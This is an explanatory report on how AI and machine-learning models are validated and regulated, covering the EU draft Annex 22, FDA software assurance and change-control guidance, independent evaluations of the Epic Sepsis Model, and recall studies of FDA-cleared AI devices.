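The draft excludes models that keep learning during use, models that can give different outputs for identical inputs, and generative AI, including large language models (LLMs). Under the draft, manufacturers should not use any of these in critical applications. They may use LLMs for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable. US bank regulators have also left generative AI out of their guidance on models.

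The draft presents the exclusions as a matter of scope and gives no argument for them. Drapeau supplies one by describing validation as a claim about continuity. A test remains good evidence only while the system in use is sufficiently like the system that the company tested. This is a strong argument against models that keep learning without supervision. After a month of learning from new tablets, the camera model that caught all 299 defects no longer exists. (For medical devices, the FDA can approve a plan for specified changes in advance.)

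The argument is weaker against variable output, because the calculation of 299 tablets doesn't assume that a model gives the same result for the same image every time. If the model's decisions have a random component, *p* is its miss rate averaged over the tablets and the randomness, and 299 catches in a row support the same 1% claim.

A deterministic model is guaranteed to give the same output only for identical image files. When the same tablet passes the camera twice, its position and the light will differ slightly, so the model may reject it the first time and accept it the second. A deterministic model can also repeat the same error, for example by consistently missing hairline cracks if it never learned to detect them.

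Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a consistent error of this kind. A European drug company had built an AI tool that read reports of deviations and proposed a risk rating for each. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable on its own. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site's deviations had always been rated medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it gave lower ratings to reports that lacked words such as "sterile".

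Neither running the tool twice on the same report nor even careful testing on held-out reports from the sterile factory would have exposed this error. The draft's rule on subgroups would probably have caught it if the company had named the packaging site in the intended use, because the test would then have had to include that site's deviations. The company's change control procedure now requires a formal change and an assessment to use the tool at a site it was not trained on.

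Repeatable output has practical advantages. An investigator can run the image of a missed tablet through the model again and get the same decision, which helps in finding the cause. A technician can run a fixed set of images every morning, and any difference from the day before means something in the system has changed. With a variable model, the technician would need many runs and a statistical test to detect the same change. These are good reasons to prefer a deterministic model when one is available, but they do not justify banning variable ones.

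Drapeau makes a similar point about existing practice. Drug companies already validate biological assays whose results vary, and they rely on staff who vary even more. In Drapeau's view, LLMs are difficult because several other problems come with the variation:

- A company that buys a model trained on much of the web cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data.
- When somebody asks the model to explain a decision, it produces more text, which may not reflect how it reached the decision.
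- The probability that the model assigns to its next word does not measure whether a statement is true, so an "undecided" flag may fail to appear when it matters.
- The supplier may alter a hosted model without the company being able to see the change.

Hidden changes to the model, unknown training data, and unreliable explanations and confidence scores are better grounds for caution than variable output. They would apply equally to an LLM set to choose the most probable next word every time, which makes its answers far more repeatable but not more accurate. A company can largely deal with the hidden changes and unknown training data by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers and testing it on deviation reports written after the model's training ended, but the explanations and confidence scores would still be unreliable. The draft recommends collecting test data after training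 as one way to keep the test data independent.

Drapeau would test the person and the model together, just as drug makers already test staff and process together in sterile filling. Staff carry out the whole filling procedure with a growth medium in place of the drug, and the room, the process and the operators pass or fail together. Under Drapeau's approach, a reviewer would qualify to use one version of one system for one task, and any change would require reassessing the qualification. The draft already contains a version of this idea, since it accepts less testing of the model where a trained operator makes the final decision and the company monitors that operator's performance.

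Bhandari's case shows how this arrangement can fail, because the people approving the ratings saw them one at a time and the error was visible only in the pattern. Drapeau concedes that people tend to trust automated output, and proposes testing whether reviewers can spot specific faults, such as an invented reference, under time pressure. That would help reviewers catch faults in a single document, but the quality team needed to look at the ratings site by site.

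### The consultation and the missing final text

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). Trade associations at that meeting wanted the final text to allow LLMs in critical applications under a robust, risk-based framework. ISPE had argued similarly, saying that the exclusions would hold back innovation and that regulators should specify the controls they expect.

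ISPE also objected to dividing applications into critical and non-critical ones, because risk is a matter of degree. It pointed out that the draft never defines "direct impact", the term on which the division depends. This is a serious weakness, because the draft's strictest rule applies only to critical applications. A tool that drafts a deviation report for a human investigator, for example, could be classified either way.

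EMA responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the drafting group met in private on the second. According to the event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency wanted advice on "guardrails", meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. It asked experts how a company would validate an adaptive model, what evidence would show that guardrails work, and whether some critical decisions are beyond what any combination of guardrails and human oversight could make acceptable. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations, so the public day probably gave more time to the case for relaxing the ban than to the case for keeping it. EMA has promised a report.

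Cuddy told O'Connell in May that the drafting group had to decide whether to classify models by their impact on patients and products instead of by whether their output varies. The exclusion is only a proposal until the final text is published, and none had appeared by 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article described Annex 22 as still a consultation draft. EMA had said in February that it expected to publish by the end of the year, but the date in its June minutes was early 2027.

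Existing rules cover some misuse of AI. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA cited a long-standing regulation on the unit's duties.

### The FDA's move away from paperwork

While European regulators were writing detailed rules for trained models, the FDA was trying to reduce the paperwork of software validation. It finished its guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, in September 2025, and replaced it in February 2026 with the current version, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*. The guidance covers software that companies use to make medical devices or run their quality systems, but not drug manufacturing or the software inside a device.

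The FDA's principle is that the burden of validation should be no greater than the risk requires. A manufacturer works out what would happen if a function failed. If the failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe, the function has a "high process risk" and may need scripted tests, in which the team records the test cases and expected results beforehand. For other functions, experienced testers can often explore the software freely and look for faults. The FDA also recommends using the logs that software already keeps instead of paper records and screenshots.

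One of the FDA's examples is a spreadsheet that plots data on defective products. A tester tries to create, read, update and delete an analysis, and finds that typing text into a number field causes an error. The company adds a rule that permits only numbers, and the spreadsheet passes a second test. The whole record is about a page long, much shorter than the thick validation files a quality department may be used to, and a software engineer would find the procedure natural.

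The guidance covers machine learning tools, but a camera like the one in the tablet example would still face demanding requirements. The FDA's examples of high process risk include software that judges whether a product is acceptable with little or no human review. In another example, software that orders materials has a lower risk if a qualified person checks them before use, and a high risk if the software checks them itself. The draft Annex 22 makes a similar allowance for human operators.

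The FDA's guidance helps less with the statistics because it has no counterpart to the European rules on locked test data or the size of subgroups. Those rules matter far more for a trained model than for a spreadsheet. The tester could fairly check the corrected spreadsheet by typing in the same text again. But if the camera misses a cracked tablet and the engineers add its photograph to the training data, the model may catch that tablet the next time only because it was trained on the photograph. To show that the repair worked, the company needs cracked tablets that are new to the model, and it needs another 299 of them to support the original 1% claim.

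## Hospitals: a sepsis model measured against different definitions

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, is harder to label than a cracked tablet, which experts can usually agree on. Doctors can often be sure of sepsis only afterwards, and researchers, public health agencies and the officials who grade hospitals all use different definitions. Which patients count as having sepsis, and the hour at which it began, depend on the definition. Anyone testing a model that warns of sepsis therefore has to choose a definition first, and the choice affects the result.

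About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic built it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model combines items from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital sets the score that triggers an alert to staff.

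### Epic's figure and Michigan's

Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis patients caught against the share of other patients falsely flagged, at every possible alert score, so the AUC does not depend on which alert score a hospital picks.

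In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical center, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) made the common mistake of reading this as the model being "only correct 63% of the time". AUC measures how often the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, not the share of its alerts that are right.

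Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients whom the model flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. Michigan's hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more. Fierce Healthcare reported that at this threshold, sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

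Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, but 183 had not received them promptly. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60% of the patients the model missed still got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 whom the model missed and doctors treated late. The model therefore flagged roughly a fifth of the patients whose treatment was late, and staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

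Epic objected to the alert score. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the set-up "hypothetical" and said that a score of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to cast a wide net, while a higher score would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said that the hospital might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

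The last point is fair, since a hospital might well consider 38 assessments worthwhile if they mean one more patient is treated on time. The complaint about the alert score is weaker. Michigan's hospital used 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have caught fewer than 33% of cases. The choice of alert score also can't explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.76, because the AUC is calculated across all possible scores.

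In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's words, Epic's model predicted sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians." Michigan used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

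### Scores that followed the doctors' suspicion

A model with that target can score well by relying on signs of what doctors are already doing. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Machine learning engineers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the inputs. Testing on held-out records does not reveal the problem, because those records contain the same kind of orders with the same timing.

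Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They kept the model and the patients the same and changed only which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
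| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that doctors had begun to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of action were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to look for sepsis. In the last row, the model did slightly worse than chance. Its positive predictive value of 5% was about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so a nurse could learn almost nothing from an alert at that stage. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the health data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

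All three AUCs are correct. Someone counting sepsis cases in old records could reasonably use the 0.87, but a hospital that wants a warning needs to know the 0.47, or something close to it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, since a patient's record contains less information before treatment starts, and some sepsis patients are easy cases that doctors treat before any warning could help.

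### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital train the model further on its own past patients. Epic also changed the target to Sepsis-3, a definition researchers commonly use, which requires both signs of infection and a measured decline in organ function. By August 2025, the new version was running in 731 hospitals.

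In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) in four health systems. This was an *external validation*, a test on people or places that played no part in a model's development, although each site had first adjusted the model to its own earlier patients. The researchers, some of whom had worked on the critical 2021 study, found that the new version performed better than the old one at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86.

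To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the alert score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value, whole stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
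| Alerts to assess per case, next four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The alert scores in the third row matter most to a hospital about to switch the model on. Epic recommends 25 as a starting point for evaluating the new version. At Michigan that score would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and at Emory it would catch more but produce extra false alarms. Part of the difference comes from local training, so the four health systems were not running quite the same model. Under change control, Emory's test results would not be enough to release Michigan's version.

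The 60% doesn't cover every sepsis case. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis during that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model gave no usable warning for them, so it caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

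The study also complicates Singh's explanation of the 2021 result, because it shows that the patients mattered as well as the definition. Under one shared definition, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 at one site and 0.84 at another. Epic's original 0.76 to 0.83 would therefore have been plausible at some hospitals, whichever definition it used. Both versions did worse where patients were sicker, and other serious illnesses can look like sepsis. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version did worse in those with more sepsis and more cancer.

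### From one alert in eight to one in sixty-nine

Michigan's positive predictive value of 13% follows from three numbers: 60% sensitivity, 83% specificity and a 4.1% incidence of sepsis. Take 10,000 patients. About 410 have sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or 246. It also flags 17% of the 9,590 patients without sepsis, or about 1,630. In all, 1,876 patients trigger an alert:

246 / (246 + 1,630) ≈ 13%

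Most alerts are false because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it. If the model caught all 410 cases with the same number of false alarms, its positive predictive value would rise to only 20%. Reducing false alarms would help more. With MetroHealth's specificity of 96%, Michigan's positive predictive value would be about 39%.

This calculation counts each patient once. If a patient's score passes 14 at any time before sepsis begins, the alert counts as a success, even if it comes two days early. A nurse may instead want to know whether the patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. When Wong and colleagues judged every score separately to answer that question, the positive predictive value fell to between 2% and 4%.

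For example, suppose a patient's score rises above 14 at eight on Monday morning and stays there until sepsis begins at eight on Tuesday morning. This is one correct alert if we count by patient. But the model produces a score every 15 minutes, or 96 in total, and only the last 16 fall within four hours of the onset. If we count each score separately, the other 80 are false alarms. A patient who never develops sepsis but whose score stays above 14 for ten hours adds another 40.

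Sepsis is also much rarer when each score is counted separately and only the next four hours are considered. Measured this way, the model's sensitivity at Michigan was 25%, its specificity was 96%, and staff would have had to assess 69 alerts to find one case. That works out to sepsis within four hours of only about one score in 400, compared with about one patient in 24 over the whole stay. Although specificity was higher than before, nearly every alert was false because cases were so rare.

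Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, made the same comparison at three hospitals near Boston that used the new version without local training. The AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value 14.5% when results were counted by patient, but 0.62 and 4% when each score was judged against the next eight hours. They argue that counting by patient overstates the model's performance. For example, patients without sepsis often go home within a few hours, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them.

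Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing the model for some hours after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53. They attribute the drop to early false alarms, which can block a later alert just as sepsis is approaching. A hospital that tests the model without silencing and then turns silencing on has not tested the system it is using.

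The right way to count depends on how the hospital uses the alerts. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the figure per patient matters, and one in eight may be tolerable. If each alert calls a nurse to the bedside, the hospital should look at the figure per score. A statement of intended use should make clear which figure applies, and "predicts sepsis" is too vague to do that.

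### One model, three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the definition. They ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, so that no clinician saw the scores and the model could not influence treatment. They had trained it on local patients from 2023 and tested it on 198,494 encounters from 2024. Then they scored the same predictions against three definitions:

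| Definition | Main purpose | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's grading of hospitals | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC's tracking of sepsis nationally | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The positive predictive values are for alert scores that balance sensitivity against specificity. A supplier could advertise 0.94 or a critic could publish 0.85, and both would be honestly reporting a test of the same model on the same people. The ranking of the definitions also depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the highest AUC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest positive predictive value, partly because more than twice as many patients meet it.

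The choice of patients had an even larger effect than the choice of definition. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and it is comparatively easy to rank them below a patient who does. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The overall figure, though correctly calculated, would mislead a hospital that wants alerts only for its admitted patients.

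The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the old one. Wong and colleagues found that the new version's AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss before doctors recognised sepsis, but their AUC under Sepsis-3 dropped to 0.75 when they stopped counting scores at the first lactate order. Precision rose in the same analysis, so the mix of patients had probably changed too.

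All these definitions can miss patients whom doctors overlook, which is a problem when the aim is to find those patients. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics. If nobody orders them for a patient with sepsis, the patient counts as not having it, and a model that correctly flagged the patient would be marked as raising a false alarm. Having doctors review the charts would help, but it is slow, and the reviewers can see only what their colleagues wrote down.

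### What a written specification would have changed

Suppose a hospital had tested the first version the way the draft Annex 22 would require a drug maker to test its tablet camera. Before testing, it would have written down the intended use, "predicting sepsis in adult inpatients", and an acceptance criterion, "an AUC of at least 0.75". It would have used billing codes, which every hospital already has, as the right answers. The model could have passed this test on new patients, with every deviation recorded and every page signed, and still failed to warn anyone in time. The specification would have kept Epic's definition of sepsis and made it look more official.

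A better specification might read: "Among admitted adults for whom nobody has yet ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, identify those who will meet Sepsis-3 within twelve hours, with no more than ten alerts per case." The first version of the model would very probably have failed it. Writing such a specification requires knowledge from clinicians who have watched how orders and diagnoses follow each other on a ward. The draft Annex 22 at least makes an expert in the process responsible for the description. Its "No decrease" clause would also have helped, because a hospital that had to compare the model with its own doctors would soon have asked whether the model flagged sepsis before the doctors noticed it.

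Many hospitals relied on Epic's figure, which is an assurance gap in the sense used here. The model came with software they already had, and the Michigan researchers blamed its spread partly on "loose federal regulations". In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial on the study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) stressed the importance of external validation, which caught the problem three years after the model's release.

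Epic prefers to defend its model by pointing to patient outcomes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the company cites published work in which the first version reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner. A low AUC would hardly matter if patients lived longer, but the mortality result also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues point out that the mortality study compared patients before and after the alerts began and used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. When staff look harder for sepsis, they also find milder cases, so the death rate among patients coded as having sepsis falls even if no lives are saved. A study could avoid this problem by randomly assigning wards to use the alerts or not and counting deaths among all patients.

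### Why statisticians say that validation never ends

Some clinical statisticians would object to calling even the second version validated. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that a test shows only how a model performed at one place and time. Patients, and the ways staff measure and record things, differ between hospitals and change over the years. Good results at dozens of sites would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results at the next one.

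A model that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on held-out images. When researchers compared patients matched on age, pain and similar factors, as well as scanner type and order priority, the AUC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently been relying on the circumstances in which staff took the image. EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, overestimated that risk by more as time passed. Early in a study that ran from 2001 to 2011, it predicted an average death rate of 5.6% when the real rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the real rate was 2.8%. Its AUC stayed roughly level because it still ranked patients about as well as before.

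Alerts from the sepsis model rose sharply at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients, as University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports. A useful model can also appear less accurate than it is, because if doctors act on an alert and prevent the illness, the record will show a false alarm.

Quality professionals would accept most of this, since they already retest after changes and re-evaluate at intervals. They would still call a model "validated", but only for a specific version, site and use. The sharper disagreement is over pass marks. Van Calster and colleagues say that fixed targets such as an AUC above 0.8 "lack scientific underpinning", while a quality system requires an acceptance criterion before release.

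A hospital can satisfy both by basing its criterion on the work the alerts will create. If its nurses can assess ten flagged patients for every real case, the positive predictive value must be at least 10%, with alerts counted as the nurses will receive them. Michigan's second version passes at 13% if each patient counts once, but fails at under 2% if every score over the next four hours counts. The hospital would have to run the test on its own patients and repeat it whenever the patients, the model or the silencing rule changed.

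## Medical devices: approving software that keeps changing

A hospital can decide when to retest its sepsis model, but a company that sells a medical device in the United States needs the FDA's permission for the first version. It generally needs permission again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Machine learning teams expect to retrain their models as new data arrive, so the FDA has had to find a way to approve future versions in advance.

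### Clearance by comparison

The FDA has three main routes to market. Premarket approval, the strictest, is for devices that could seriously injure patients. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Nearly all AI devices take the third route, 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counted 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023, of which 668 (96.7%) came through 510(k).

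Suppose a company makes software that flags chest X-rays on which a feeding tube seems misplaced. The company names an older product with the same intended use and shows that the differences in technology raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. It does not have to run a trial on patients, and companies often test on stored images. Of the 305 devices in Lin's study whose public summaries indicated when the data were collected, 252 relied only on existing records.

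The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device, without rigorous clinical testing. Lin and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can then add up over several generations of devices. The FDA's quality rules separately require the manufacturer to validate the device for its intended use, but the public summary of a clearance often contains little of the evidence from that validation.

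### What studies of cleared devices found

Lin and colleagues found that nearly half of those summaries (323) gave no study design and only 166 reported the device's sensitivity. Six reported data from a randomized trial, and three reported patient outcomes. Among summaries that gave the size of the test, the median was 300 participants. If 30 of those 300 had the condition and the device detected 27 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

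Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered prospective trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a trial, although four of the trials turned out to be retrospective. In 28 of the 34, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Only three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

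The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's own summaries and could have missed later ones. A trial that counts deaths would also be excessive for software that only measures an organ on a scan. The lack of outcome data becomes an assurance gap when a hospital buys a device believing it makes patients healthier.

Two studies compared this evidence with recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, in 182 recall events. Of those events, 43% came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Among the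 recalled devices, those tested on past records averaged 1.9 recalls and those tested prospectively averaged 2.0, so the study gives no sign that prospective testing led to fewer recalls.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices from much the same FDA list, 43 of which had been recalled:

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
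|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The first two rows show that recalls were two-thirds less common among devices with a clinical study. The last two rows suggest that hardware may explain the difference, since it can fail in ways unrelated to the model. Lin's list of recalls includes a faulty locking mechanism, a probe handle that could crack and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. A study of diagnostic accuracy probably wouldn't have caught any of these.

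When Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other characteristics, most of the difference disappeared. For an otherwise typical device, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

Neither study can show that clinical testing prevents recalls, because careful companies may both run more studies and build better products. Widely sold devices also give users more chances to find faults, which may be why public companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Some companies may have done validation that the public summary left out. Recalls are also a poor measure of a model's accuracy. If the feeding tube software misses more tubes than its maker claimed, each hospital may see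 only a few unrelated mistakes.

### A plan for changes that have not happened yet

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies ask for approval of future changes along with the device. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The FDA explained what a plan for these changes should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a company with an authorized plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Drug factories also assess each change under change control, but with a device plan the regulator agrees to the changes and their tests in advance.

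A plan has three parts. The first, the *description of modifications*, lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new images to reduce false alarms or accepting images from more X-ray machines. It states whether people or software will install the updates, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same updates. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of the feeding tube software retrains it on the same images to detect collapsed lungs as well, with equal accuracy. The company must make a new submission because nobody has reviewed the device for that purpose.

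The *modification protocol* describes how the company will make and test each change. It covers four matters:

- **Data:** where new images will come from, who will label them, and how the company will keep test images away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** what will trigger it and which parts of the model may change.
- **Performance:** the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for the new version.
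- **Updates:** how the company will install the new version, inform users, monitor results and, where applicable, return to an earlier version.

If a new version fails its acceptance criteria, the company must record the failure and not release the version. It may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A quality professional would recognise this as the rule against testing into compliance.

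The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For example, retraining might reduce false alarms, and adding support for a new X-ray machine might be harmless, but the retrained model could do badly on images from that machine.

In another FDA example, a company retrains ventilator software but has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. The law then requires the company to make a new submission, even though its plan listed the change itself.

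### A retrained classifier and a three-point margin

The FDA's examples use letters in place of numerical pass marks, so the numbers here are invented. The feeding tube software catches 90% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity), and the company wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under its plan, the company can release the retrained version only if false alarms fall significantly and it can show, with 95% confidence, that sensitivity has not dropped by more than three percentage points. Statisticians call the sensitivity check a non-inferiority test. Choosing the three-point margin is a clinical judgement, because it means accepting up to 30 more missed tubes for every 1,000 misplaced ones.

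The company runs both versions on 500 new X-rays that show misplaced tubes. The original catches 450. The retrained version misses 20 of those but catches 15 that the original missed, for a total of 445. The estimated change is

(15 − 20) / 500 = −1.0 percentage point.

Only the 35 images on which the versions disagree add uncertainty to this comparison. The standard error is approximately √35 / 500, or 1.18 points, and the lower confidence limit is

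−1.0 − (1.645 × 1.18) ≈ −2.9 points.

The retrained version passes narrowly. With 200 images and the same proportions, the lower limit would be −4.1 points and the version would fail. An engineer might accurately report "no significant drop in sensitivity" from that smaller test, but the plan requires more because a small test can easily miss a real drop.

A version whose true sensitivity is one point lower than the previous version's has about an even chance of passing this test. If the company compared each version only with the previous one, five such updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 85% without any of them breaking the rule. The FDA therefore wants companies to compare each new version with both the previous one and the original. Similarly, the law requires a competitor that uses this software as its predicate to compare its own product with the version from before the planned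 changes, unless a later submission has cleared the changed version.

### One test set for every update

Misplaced tubes are uncommon, so the company may be tempted to reuse its 500 images for every update. Suppose its engineers look at the 50 images the original missed and add similar ones to the training data. The next version catches 30 of those 50 but misses 30 that the original caught. Both versions catch 450 of the 500, the lower confidence limit is about −2.5 points, and the new version passes.

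On 500 fresh images, the original again misses 50. The new version catches only ten of those 50, because it has not trained on images that closely resemble them, and it misses another 30 that the original caught. Its sensitivity is 86%, four points below the original's, so it would fail the test. Comparing the two versions on the old images could not reveal this, because the engineers had fitted only the new version to those images.

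Keeping the images secret prevents this, but choosing the highest scorer still inflates the result, as it did with the twenty models. If the company retrains every three months for three years without real improvement, and always keeps the version that has scored highest on the same 500 images, the recorded sensitivity will rise to about 91.4% while the true figure stays at 90%. This assumes the versions disagree about as often as in the first example. The test set also grows out of date. If hospitals switch to a tube that looks different on an X-ray, the old images will not show whether the software can find it.

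An appendix to the FDA's guidance includes a question about what measures the company will take if it plans to use test data more than once, but the guidance sets no limit on reuse. A company could add new test images for each update, retire old ones, and tell its engineers only whether a version passed.

### When the supplier can change the model

The plan works for the feeding tube software because the task is narrow and the company controls the model. Every input is a chest X-ray, and experts usually agree on where the tube is. The company decides when to retrain, and it can run the old and new versions side by side or restore the old one.

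A hypothetical device reads messages from patients and advises them how urgently to seek care. It sends each message to a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The model runs on its supplier's computers. The supplier updates the model to make it better at programming, and the medical advice changes too. The device maker could not have described this change in advance or written a protocol for the retraining. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the maker cannot repeat the comparison or return to that version.

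Testing is also harder because patients can write almost anything, and two different replies may both be acceptable. Sensitivity therefore covers only part of what could go wrong. The maker can limit some of these problems with a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of its withdrawal, but the maker would still have to validate the replacement before the old version was withdrawn.

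FDA policy on such devices is at an early stage. The guidance on plans for predetermined changes is final, but the broader draft guidance on the whole life cycle of AI devices was still unfinished in October 2026. For generative AI there is only a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026. The FDA states on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

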